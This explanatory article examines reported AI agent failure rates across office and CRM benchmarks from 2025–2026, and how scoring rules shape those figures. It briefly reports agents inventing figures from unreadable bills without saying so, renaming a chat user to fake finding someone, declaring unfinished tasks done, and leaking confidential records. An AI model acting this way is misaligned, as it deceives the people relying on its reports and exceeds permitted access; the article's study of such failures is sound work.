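# Thomas Claburn's reporting on how often AI agents fail

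## What did Thomas Claburn report about AI agents?

Thomas Claburn is a senior reporter at The Register, a technology news site, where he covers software and cloud computing. He previously worked for Wired and InformationWeek, according to Live Forever Club's *Thomas Claburn*, and has written about business and technology since 1996, according to an older author page, Dark Reading's *Thomas Claburn*. In 2025 he reported on two studies of AI agents and a forecast about them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had put agents to work in a simulated office, and the software company Salesforce had studied how well agents handle customer records and sales. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Claburn contrasted the marketing of agents with their measured performance. This account is based on the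 two studies and the forecast, not on the text of his articles.

The Carnegie Mellon study's finding that agents fail about 70 percent of the time was repeated much more widely than its other numbers. Readers who don't know what an agent is or how researchers score one can easily misread that figure.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, in a loop to reach a goal. An ordinary chatbot takes in a message, returns text and stops. The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recounts collecting 211 definitions from people on Twitter before adopting more or less the definition above.

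*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the Carnegie Mellon benchmark, which is set in an imaginary software firm with its own internal websites, where a language model simulates the agent's colleagues. In one task, the agent has to manage a "sprint", the fixed period in which a software team works through a list of issues. It has to move the unfinished issues to the next sprint, tell the people responsible, and run a script that measures how much of the project's code the tests cover. Then it has to write and share a summary report, and revise it after comments from the project manager.

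A chatbot with no tools could give a sensible explanation of how to close a sprint, and perhaps draft the messages, but a person would still have to move the issues, which an agent must do itself. At each step, the model receives the history of its earlier actions and the current state of the browser or terminal, and it produces one action, such as a click, a command or a few lines of code. Software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then produces the next action. The best agent in the study needed an average of about 27 steps per task.

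In the run that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent found and moved the unfinished issues in the firm's task tracker and messaged the right people on the firm's chat system. It copied the project's code from the repository but failed to run the coverage script, and it did not complete the report or the revision. The scoring rule determines whether this run counts as a failure, a half success or something in between.

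### How researchers score an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks. The designers divided each task into checkpoints worth points, and in most cases a short program checks whether the agent has reached them, for example by looking for a file or a changed record. For looser deliverables, such as a written report, a language model grades the work. It matters that the check goes beyond the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by writing that it has booked a flight. The outcome to check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

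The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes in full, and the failure rate is the remainder. By this measure the sprint run counts for nothing, exactly as if the agent had never started. Partial credit is points for the steps that an agent did correctly in a task it did not finish. Xu and colleagues calculate a score for each task like this:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

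The sprint run earned 2 of 2 points for moving the issues, 1 of 1 for the messages, 1 of 2 for the code, and 0 of 3 for the report and its revision. With 4 of 8 points, its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The score is only half the share of points earned because Xu and colleagues wanted a large bonus for finishing.

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. As Anthropic points out, a benchmark score measures the model and the harness together, and the choice of harness can affect the score a lot. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in two harnesses. It completed 8.6 percent of the tasks in OpenHands, where a single agent does everything, and 4.0 percent in OWL RolePlay, where a main agent delegates work such as browsing to other agents.

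A single-turn request contains all the information the agent needs, while a multi-turn request requires the agent to ask for the rest. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task or a slightly changed version of it. An agent can be less reliable than its average success rate suggests. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time (0.75³).

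### What vendors said agents would do

Outside engineering, people often used "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee, which Willison called his least favourite definition. The label also covered very different products. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) collected 102 products that companies marketed as AI agents, and separated "marketed-as-agentic" products from "operationally agentic" ones. Operationally agentic products had at least some of a list of properties, such as acting in other software, working through several steps, and letting the user supervise and correct the work.

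Their examples include Salesforce's Agentforce, the most useful case here because the company's own researchers later measured agents on similar work. Salesforce (2024) unveiled Agentforce on 12 September 2024 as a suite of autonomous agents for service, sales, marketing and commerce. The company promised "reliable and accurate results" and contrasted the agents with "now-outdated copilots and chatbots", which it said struggled with complex or multi-step tasks. It said Agentforce would plan and carry out any task without human intervention, though it could also hand a conversation over to an employee. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, set a goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025. Agentforce went on general sale on 29 October 2024, when Salesforce (2024) wrote that customers at its annual conference had learned that "if you can describe it, Agentforce can do it."

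Salesforce cited the publisher Wiley, an early customer, which reported a rise of more than 40 percent in resolved cases over its old chatbot. Salesforce also described the results as 33 percent more accurate than those of other available products. Both figures are relative, so a buyer can't use them to work out the agent's success rate or how much work will be left for the staff. Wiley's figure would roughly fit a rise from 30 to 42 percent of cases resolved, or from 60 to 84 percent.

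OpenAI's public claims were broader and a little more hedged. On 6 January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported the prediction the next day. The company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, gave more modest examples, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport revisited both statements in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* and concluded that agents had not joined the workforce that year.

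In May 2025, eight months after the Agentforce launch, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) reported in *CRMArena-Pro* that leading agents completed about 58 percent of single-turn tasks and 35 percent of multi-turn ones. They tested the agents in a test installation of Salesforce's own software filled with synthetic data. All the researchers worked at Salesforce AI Research, the group that had created the reasoning engine inside Agentforce.

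Huang and colleagues evaluated general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, not Agentforce as customers buy it, so their results don't directly test the advertising. A company that tailors an agent to one narrow job may well get better results. But Salesforce had advertised agents that resolve customer cases and qualify sales leads, and the benchmark includes both kinds of task. A success rate of 35 percent is hard to reconcile with the claim that the product can do anything a customer can describe.

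### What "70 percent" means

In *The Percentage of Tasks AI Agents Are Currently Failing At*, written for the news site Futurism, Wilkins presented the Carnegie Mellon result to general readers as a failure rate. He reported that the best agent, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to complete office tasks 70 percent of the time, which is consistent with the paper's 30.3 percent success rate. He added that counting partly completed tasks lowers the failure rate to 61.7 percent. This looks like a slip, since the partial-credit score was 39.3 percent, which leaves 60.7. That remainder is also not a share of failed tasks. Wilkins also quotes vendors' promises and, within a few paragraphs of the test score, gives Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects, which is a prediction about company budgets.

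Some later accounts were even less accurate. In October 2025, *Researchers Give Artificial Intelligence Failing Grade in use by Employees* (Swaney, 2025) described two studies with no author in common as a single study by Carnegie Mellon and Salesforce, and put the failure rates near 70 percent. Confusing the two is understandable, since a multi-turn success rate of 35 percent also means that agents failed about two thirds of the tasks. In the same month, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) correctly reported that the best agents completed 30 percent of 175 workplace tasks in a simulation of a small software firm.

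The study supports only a narrow claim, that one agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the OpenHands harness, left 122 of 175 test tasks unfinished in the first half of 2025. The failure rate varies with the model. PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?* covered the same benchmark when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the top performer with a 24 percent success rate, which would have made the headline failure rate 76 percent. The choice of tasks can make a much larger difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also cites a test of open-ended web tasks, such as planning trips, in which the best model succeeded only 12 percent of the time. But Shome and colleagues deliberately chose simple tasks for a study of two commercial agents, and their 31 participants generally completed them.

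An agent can fail 70 percent of office tasks even if it gets most steps right, because one failed step is enough to leave a task unfinished. Oliver Wyman's *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise* calculates that if each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, a five-step task succeeds about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from a mistake, which is probably too pessimistic for agents that can notice an error and try again.

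Given Gemini's average score of 39.3 percent and success rate of 30.3 percent, the partial-credit formula implies that it earned about 48 percent of the available points on an average task and about 26 percent on the tasks it did not finish. So the agent had usually done something on the unfinished tasks, but most of the work, by the designers' weighting, was missing.

For the Salesforce study, reading a failure as a wrong answer is closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues scored many of their tasks by exact match, such as choosing the queue for a service case, and a failure on those tasks normally means a wrong or missing answer. But the study's failure rates, about 42 percent for single-turn tasks and 65 percent for multi-turn ones, apply to work in a customer database, not to questions in general.

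Neither study supports a third claim, that 70 percent of agent *projects* fail. A project is a company's decision to spend money on an agent for some purpose, and it can succeed even if the agent often fails. An agent that resolves 30 percent of customer inquiries and passes the rest to staff without annoying anyone could easily pay for itself. An agent that completes 95 percent of its tasks might still be worth cancelling if the remaining 5 percent are expensive mistakes that nobody catches. Gartner's forecast is about decisions of this sort. The reasons Wilkins lists from it are runaway costs, vague business value and security risks, not success rates on test tasks, so the forecast of more than 40 percent can neither confirm nor contradict the Carnegie Mellon figure.

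Xu and colleagues advise against using the benchmark alone to judge whether a particular job is in danger of full automation, because they did not cover all the tasks in any occupation. A success rate of 30 percent does not mean that agents could replace 30 percent of the staff.

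## What did the Carnegie Mellon and Salesforce studies measure?

The 30 percent in the Carnegie Mellon study is an average over tasks that the researchers wrote, so it depends heavily on what they chose to include. Xu and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They looked for jobs that employ many people at good salaries, and dropped those that need physical labour, such as nursing. They chose a software company as the setting because it also needs managers, accountants and personnel staff. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours writing the tasks and the programs that check them.

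### The simulated firm

The firm develops databases and other software. Its four internal websites run real open-source programs: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project planning and RocketChat for chat. The researchers can reset all four, so every agent starts from the same state.

The agent has 17 colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays them, using a profile that gives each one a role and duties. These colleagues often have information that the task description leaves out. In one task, the agent has to ask two employees when they are free so that it can arrange a meeting between them.

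Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helps to grade 51 of the 175 tasks. Using a language model to simulate colleagues and grade work could distort the scores, but Xu's team found few such errors. When they examined an early version of the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues, they found that a colleague had caused a problem in only one run.

Agents can also earn points for contacting the right colleague. In one finance task, the agent has to complete a section of an American tax form, using the firm's accounts and the official instructions, and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Correct answers to all 16 questions earn 5 points, and contacting the director earns 3. An agent that completes the form correctly by guessing the ambiguous answers, without contacting the director, gets 5 of the 8 points and a partial score of 0.5 × 5/8 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.31. The task counts as a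 failure in the success rate, even though the form is correct.

### What the best agent completed

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 53 of the 175 tasks, or 30.3 percent. At about $4.20 per task, each completed task cost nearly $14. GPT-4o was cheaper to run, at $1.30 per task, but it completed only 8.6 percent of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $15. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller Google model, completed 11.4 percent at $0.60 per task, or roughly $5 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of finding out which tasks failed.

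All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Xu and colleagues published the results in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in a newer version of the OpenHands harness than GPT-4o did, which may explain part of the gap between them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a success rate of 30.3 percent and a partial score of 39.3 percent. The difference of 9.0 points comes from the 69.7 percent of tasks that it did not finish. Each unfinished task is scored at half the share of its points that the agent earned, so Gemini earned about 26 percent of the points on those tasks (2 × 9.0/69.7 ≈ 0.26). The last column of the table applies the same calculation to each kind of work.

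| Kind of work | Tasks | Completed | Success rate | Points earned on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 26 | 37.7% | 24% |
| Project management | 28 | 11 | 39.3% | 44% |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 | 34.5% | 32% |
| Data science | 14 | 2 | 14.3% | 13% |
| Administration | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 13% |
| Finance | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 29% |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 18% |
| All | 175 | 53 | 30.3% | 26% |

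Software engineering makes up almost 40 percent of the benchmark. If each of the seven kinds of work counted equally, the success rate would be about 23 percent. The smaller categories have too few tasks for precise comparisons, though. For example, one more success in finance would have doubled the rate there.

### Why coding went better than paperwork

The agents did much better at programming than at administration, though most people would find programming harder to learn. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers compete on well-known coding benchmarks and have a great deal of public code to train on, whereas firms keep their spreadsheets and expense claims private. This is plausible but probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on project management and human resources, where most of the work presumably needs little code.

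The website a task uses seems to matter at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 9 of the 70 tasks that required ownCloud, where the firm keeps its documents and spreadsheets, or 13 percent. It completed 44 of the other 105, or 42 percent. Xu and colleagues blame the low rate on the complicated interface of online office software.

One trivial obstacle on ownCloud was a welcome pop-up. The OpenHands agent, which reads web pages as text, often got stuck because it failed to click the "x" to close it. A better browsing tool might have prevented some of these failures without any change to the model, but it's hard to tell how many. OWL RolePlay, the other harness, works from what is visible on the page and had less trouble with the pop-up, but it was running weaker models and completed none of the 70 ownCloud tasks.

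Other failures were more about judgement. One agent had to ask a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting Chen. In another task, the agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question on the chat site, so it gave another user that person's name. This is more worrying than getting stuck, because anyone who glanced at the result might think the agent had found the right person.

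### How people do on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues had people complete every task to check that it was possible, but did not measure how well people perform. A single task can take several hours, and hiring enough qualified workers would have cost too much. Without a human baseline, a 70 percent failure rate is hard to interpret, since skilled employees might fail some tasks too.

A later study involving some of the same researchers partly fills this gap. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelance professionals with four agents on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TheAgentCompany. On average, the people scored 84.6 percent and the agents 47.3 percent. The best agent, Manus, scored 53.0 percent.

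These figures seem to include partial credit, because an agent that attempted four tasks once each could not otherwise score 34.4 percent. So the 47.3 percent shouldn't be compared with Gemini's success rate of 30.3 percent. A better comparison is Gemini's share of points across all of TheAgentCompany, about 48 percent. The human score also includes some AI-assisted work, since the freelancers could use any software they liked and about a quarter of their recorded sessions involved AI tools.

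In this smaller study the agents did worst at engineering, where they averaged 25.0 percent and people averaged 91.7 percent. There were only four engineering tasks, and they involved a lot of work besides writing code, such as setting up software and launching servers. Wang and colleagues also report that the ChatGPT agent had trouble getting into the test websites. The agents' advantage in coding in the original study may therefore apply more to writing code than to software engineering as a whole. People did worst at routine computation (71.5 percent), such as matching invoices or extracting figures from bills, so agents may struggle with paperwork partly because it is easy to get wrong.

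Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. On tasks that both freelancers and agents completed, the agents took 88 percent less time. But someone who has to check every figure against the original bills may save very little.

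Xu and colleagues name other limits. They tried only two harnesses. The tasks are fairly straightforward because a program has to be able to check the results, and they include no open-ended work such as designing a new product. People familiar with such workplaces wrote most of the tasks from their own experience, so the tasks may not match what employees actually do.

### The Salesforce benchmark

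CRMArena-Pro is narrower, covering only customer relationship management (CRM), the records and routines a company uses to deal with its customers. Huang and colleagues filled their test installation with the records of two imaginary companies, about 55,000 for one that sells to consumers and 29,000 for one that sells to other businesses. The 19 kinds of task include assigning a complaint to the right employee, checking a price quote against company policy, and finding out who closes deals fastest. Each kind has 100 queries per company, for a total of 3,800, and another 480 queries test how agents handle confidential information.

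Twenty professionals, most of them in sales, tried a few of the tasks and rated how realistic the set-up was. About two thirds of the ratings for the business data were "realistic" or "very realistic", and the share was slightly lower for the consumer data. The sessions were a check on the benchmark, so they provide no human success rate to compare with the agents'.

Each kind of task has a single-turn and a multi-turn version. For example, when the task is to assign a complaint, the company's rule is to choose the employee who has closed the most cases about a similar issue, breaking ties by experience with the product and then by workload. In the single-turn version, the request includes the whole rule. In the multi-turn version, a language model plays a user who knows the rule but reveals information gradually, so the agent has to ask for it.

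Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best averages in both versions, except that OpenAI's o1 was slightly ahead on multi-turn consumer tasks. Its success rates (in percent) were:

| Skill (kinds of task) | Consumer, single-turn | Consumer, multi-turn | Business, single-turn | Business, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a workflow (2) | 90.0 | 40.0 | 83.0 | 54.5 |
| Checking policy (4) | 42.0 | 25.8 | 41.0 | 27.0 |
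| Finding and interpreting text (5) | 36.2 | 19.8 | 34.7 | 20.7 |
| Querying the database (8) | 64.9 | 35.9 | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| Reported average | 58.3 | 30.0 | 54.1 | 35.1 |

The well-known fall from 58 to 35 percent compares single-turn tasks on consumer data with multi-turn tasks on business data. When the type of data is the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell between single-turn and multi-turn tasks from 58.3 to 30.0 percent on consumer data and from 54.1 to 35.1 percent on business data. The well-known figures therefore understate the drop on consumer data, where the rate fell by almost half, and overstate it on business data.

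The averages give each skill equal weight, although workflow covers only two kinds of task and database queries cover eight. If each kind of task counted equally, the single-turn averages would be about 55 and 51 percent. The high workflow scores measure only how well agents choose who should handle a customer's complaint or a sales lead. In the single-turn version, the agent already has the rule for choosing, which probably explains why the workflow score on consumer data falls from 90 to 40 percent when the agent has to ask for it.

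Huang and colleagues looked at 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures and found that in 9 the agent had not gathered all the information it needed. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. Better models generally asked more questions. The simulated user was at fault in only one of the 20 cases, though its instructions contain a mistake. In one of the examples of how it should behave, the user needs the employee with the shortest handling time but asks for the one with the longest.

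Huang and colleagues published a journal version in 2026 with the same headline figures, which still come from models from 2024 and 2025.

### How much depends on the tools

The agents in this benchmark had only two tools, a language for precise database queries and another for keyword searches, but a company that installs an agent can give it many more. Salesforce's *Better LLM Agents for CRM Tasks* describes a follow-up that tested a GPT-4o agent on five kinds of database task. The agent solved 33 percent of the tasks with the original tools, and about 91 percent once programmers had written a function for each kind. One function finds the employee with the shortest or longest handling time, so the agent only has to fill in the dates and a few other details.

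The functions did not help with three other kinds of task, where the agent's success rate stayed at 31 percent. Giving the agent a worked example with the actual queries raised the rate to 72 percent, while a description in ordinary language raised it to 54 percent. Salesforce takes this as evidence that agents can generalise from a single example. But the example it prints is about how quickly employees close deals, which is one of the three kinds of task in the test, so some of the improvement may come from copying.

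Even so, the follow-up is a good reason not to treat 58 or 35 percent as the best these models can do. The original test measured agents that knew almost nothing about the company and had no tools made for the job. Salesforce's *Evaluate LLM Agents for Enterprise Applications with CRMArena-Pro*, which announced the benchmark, was more sober than the company's advertising. It says that AI that impresses in a lab "often stumbles in the messy, multi-turn world of enterprise operations".

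### Confidential information

The remaining 480 queries are requests for information that an agent should refuse to reveal, such as another customer's order, internal performance figures, or the company's private rules for discounts. Agents given the standard instructions almost never refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 0.4 percent of single-turn queries about the business data, or about one in 240.

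Huang and colleagues then added an explicit instruction to decline such requests. Gemini's refusals rose to 24.2 percent, but its success rate on two kinds of legitimate customer request fell from 38.8 to 33.1 percent. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, went from no refusals to 62.9 percent. Its success rate on legitimate requests did not fall, although it had completed only 8.5 percent of them before the instruction.

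The grader, another language model, looked only for a clear refusal, so an agent that tried and failed to find someone's order would count the same as one that disclosed it. Given how little the added instruction achieved with these models, it would have been much safer for a company to block the agent's access to such records than to rely on the agent to keep them secret.

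## Do the failure rates of 2025 still hold?

Agents almost certainly fail less often now on the tasks that the Carnegie Mellon and Salesforce researchers set. It's hard to say by how much, because nobody appears to have published a 2026 score for a newer model on either TheAgentCompany or CRMArena-Pro.

The latest results on TheAgentCompany's tasks date from October 2025. In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) adapted all 175 tasks and compared agents that used the firm's websites through a browser, as before, with agents that called small dedicated tools, such as one that sends a message or merges a code change. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 40.0 percent of the tasks with the browser and 42.3 percent when it searched for tools itself. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 31.4 percent with the browser and 48.0 percent when the researchers gave it the tools each task required, the best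 result in the study. The lowest failure rate therefore fell from 70 to 60 percent within a few months, with a newer model in much the same harness, and to 52 percent when the agent was given the required tools.

Some of the remaining failures had little to do with tools. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues looked at tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. In half of these failures, the agent found the right tools but neglected details of its instructions. For example, when it was told to delete all the firm's code repositories, it deleted only some. These models are now more than a year old, and a current one would presumably do better.

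### An old test that agents have nearly solved

The clearest evidence of progress comes from WorkBench, a 2024 office benchmark that two of its creators reran two years later. It simulates a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. In one task, the agent must check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting at the earliest free time. A program compares the final state of the databases with the correct one.

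In March 2024 the best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 43 percent of the 690 tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) found that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26 to 1.9 percent of tasks.

Part of the rise comes from changes to the test. Styles and Miller corrected errors in the tasks and answers, some of which had penalised agents for following the instructions. They also replaced a harness that had to pick GPT-4's commands out of ordinary text. When they scored both versions of the benchmark in the same way, GPT-4 got 49 percent on the old one and 57 percent on the corrected one. The fairer comparison is therefore between 57 and 97.7 percent, which is still a fall in the failure rate from 43 to 2.3 percent.

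Styles and Miller's own figures don't support their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks and caused harmful side effects in about 13 of them, whereas GPT-4 did harm in fewer than half of its failures in 2024. Harm has become much rarer because agents fail less often, but a failure is now more likely to cause harm.

WorkBench was also always an easier test than TheAgentCompany. GPT-5 completed 84.3 percent of WorkBench's tasks and, with a browser, 40.0 percent of TheAgentCompany's. o3, another OpenAI model from 2025, completed 77.4 and 22.9 percent. An agent in WorkBench has 26 ready-made tools, no web pages to navigate, and an inbox of only 500 emails. The tasks and answers have been on the internet since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller cannot separate memorization from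 skill, and advise readers to treat the rise as an upper bound on real progress.

### Why newer tests still show high failure rates

Agents do much worse on two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agent has to search 789 documents, some of them out of date, work out which of 601 business operations it needs, and question a simulated customer. The reference solutions take 112 tool calls on average, while WorkBench allows at most 20 steps.

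An agent succeeds in BizAgentBench only if it reaches the customer's goal, follows the rules at every step, and leaves protected records alone. For example, if an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20, an agent that pays out all $60 fails, even if a refund later restores the balance. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0 percent of tasks and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3 percent. The gap between them means little, since the benchmark has only 50 tasks and Opus 5 attempted each one once.

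The strict rules explain only a small part of these failures. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal in 64.7 percent of its attempts and lost just over three points for breaking a rule along the way. In its other failures, it did not do what the customer needed. Most of the other models lost no more points for breaking rules than GPT-6 Sol did. The main exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which reached the goal in 42.0 percent of attempts but succeeded by the strict measure in 32.7 percent.

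Agents still have difficulty asking for information, as they did in the Salesforce study. Zhao and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that succeeded in 43.3 percent of attempts under normal conditions. Giving it the right documents raised the rate to 50.0 percent. Putting everything the customer knew into the opening request raised it to 70.0 percent. The researchers did not run this experiment on the two leading models, so the gap may be smaller for them.

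The other new benchmark, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), covers everyday personal tasks. It tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks, written from patterns in more than 10 million requests to AI assistants. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4 percent. The harness made little difference on average, but GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7 percent in one and 53.2 percent in another.

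An agent can fail one of these tasks over a minor mistake. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. Across all the models, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the right files. These are real failures, because the agent ignored an instruction, but they count as much as choosing a restaurant that is closed for a private event.

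This all-or-nothing scoring helps explain the high failure rates. A typical ShellBench task has seven or eight requirements. An agent with a 94 percent chance of meeting each of eight independent requirements has only a 61 percent chance of passing (0.94⁸). Grading errors may add some failures. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, judges 90 of the tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions on single requirements, they agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails.

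New benchmarks are also hard by design. A test that every leading model passes can't rank them, so researchers look for tasks that current models still fail. Koc and colleagues tried each task on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to judge its difficulty before accepting it. Terminal-Bench, a series of tests of command-line work, is another example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.8 percent on an older version, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and 34.4 percent on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. The two scores come from different harnesses, but harder tasks probably explain most of the 51-point drop.

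The 70 percent failure rate of 2025 and the roughly 40 percent of late 2026 come from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure how much agents have improved. The newer tasks are probably harder for agents, at least in BizAgentBench, and if so, the improvement is larger than the two figures suggest.

### How often agents succeed every time

Two agents can have the same average success rate even if one always completes the same tasks and the other succeeds at random. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol three times on each of 50 tasks to find out which kind of agent it was. It succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts but completed only 20 tasks (40.0 percent) all three times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would complete about 23 percent of tasks all three times (0.613³). The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on certain tasks.

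The clustering is far from complete, though. The agent succeeded on 92 of the 150 attempts, and 60 of those successes were on the 20 tasks it always completed. The other 32 were spread over the remaining 30 tasks, with at most two on each. So the agent succeeded on one attempt and failed on another for at least 16 tasks, almost a third of the benchmark. If a company tries GPT-6 Sol once on a task like those in the benchmark and it succeeds, the next two attempts will both succeed only about 65 percent of the time (40.0/61.3).

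GPT-6 Astra's results in ShellBench are similar. It passed 48.8 percent of tasks on all three attempts and 75.1 percent at least once, so it never passed about a quarter of the tasks and had mixed results on another quarter. Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of this variation may come from the judge, which graded each attempt only once.

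Repeating a task is only one way to test reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups, using ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table gives a simplified version of the main ones.

| Group | What it covers | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
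| Consistency | Same result when the agent repeats a task | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Match between the agent's stated confidence and its results | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where outcome is 1 or 0 |
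| Safety | Broken rules and how much harm they do | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity |

An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts at a task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, for consistency. An agent that always fails scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

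They applied the measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general research questions and one of customer service, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. In the current figures from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds in 16.7 percent of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds in 80.0 percent and scores 0.85. The contrast between accuracy and reliability is smaller when measured by the remaining room for improvement. The most accurate agent fails about three quarters less often than the least accurate, and its reliability score is about half as far from perfect.

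The agents coped well when a tool crashed or timed out, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. They were also poor at telling which of their own answers were wrong. This skill matters a lot in an office, because an agent that can reliably spot doubtful cases can pass them to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues later corrected their consistency formula, which had given a score of zero to any task with mixed results. They also closed several loopholes that let agents look up the answers to the research questions. Their main finding held after both changes, and it also held for newer models. On the research questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The group has not published results for the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable.

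High enough accuracy might eventually make all this unimportant. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this possibility but think unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need to succeed 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time. Even Claude Fable 5 failed about one in 43 tasks on WorkBench, far more than the one in 1,000 that a 99.9 percent success rate allows. Most office work doesn't need such high accuracy, particularly if someone checks the result.

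### What happens to a document after many edits

All of these benchmarks start each task afresh. A person who repeatedly gives an AI system the same document runs a different risk: small errors can build up unnoticed. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied this at Microsoft Research in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 fields from accounting to music notation.

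The researchers gave a model a real document and a reversible instruction, such as splitting a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the model was given those files and told to merge them back into one ledger in date order. If it made no mistakes, the result matched the original, so nobody had to write an answer key. A program for each field compared the content and ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g.

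Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and no one checked the document in between. On average, the 19 models corrupted half of the content. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted about 25 percent. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98 percent of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

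Most of the damage came early. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 percent of the content in the first round trip and only 0.6 points in the last, perhaps because the edits repeat and a model can't lose the same detail twice. Someone who asks for one or two edits should expect much less than 25 percent damage, though even 3 percent could include a wrong amount in a ledger.

The main experiment tested models without tools, so it did not measure agents. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models a basic harness for reading and writing files and running code. With the harness, the models scored 6 points lower on average and mostly rewrote whole files instead of making small changes with code. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, lost only about 3 points and used code more often, so stronger models may make better use of such tools.

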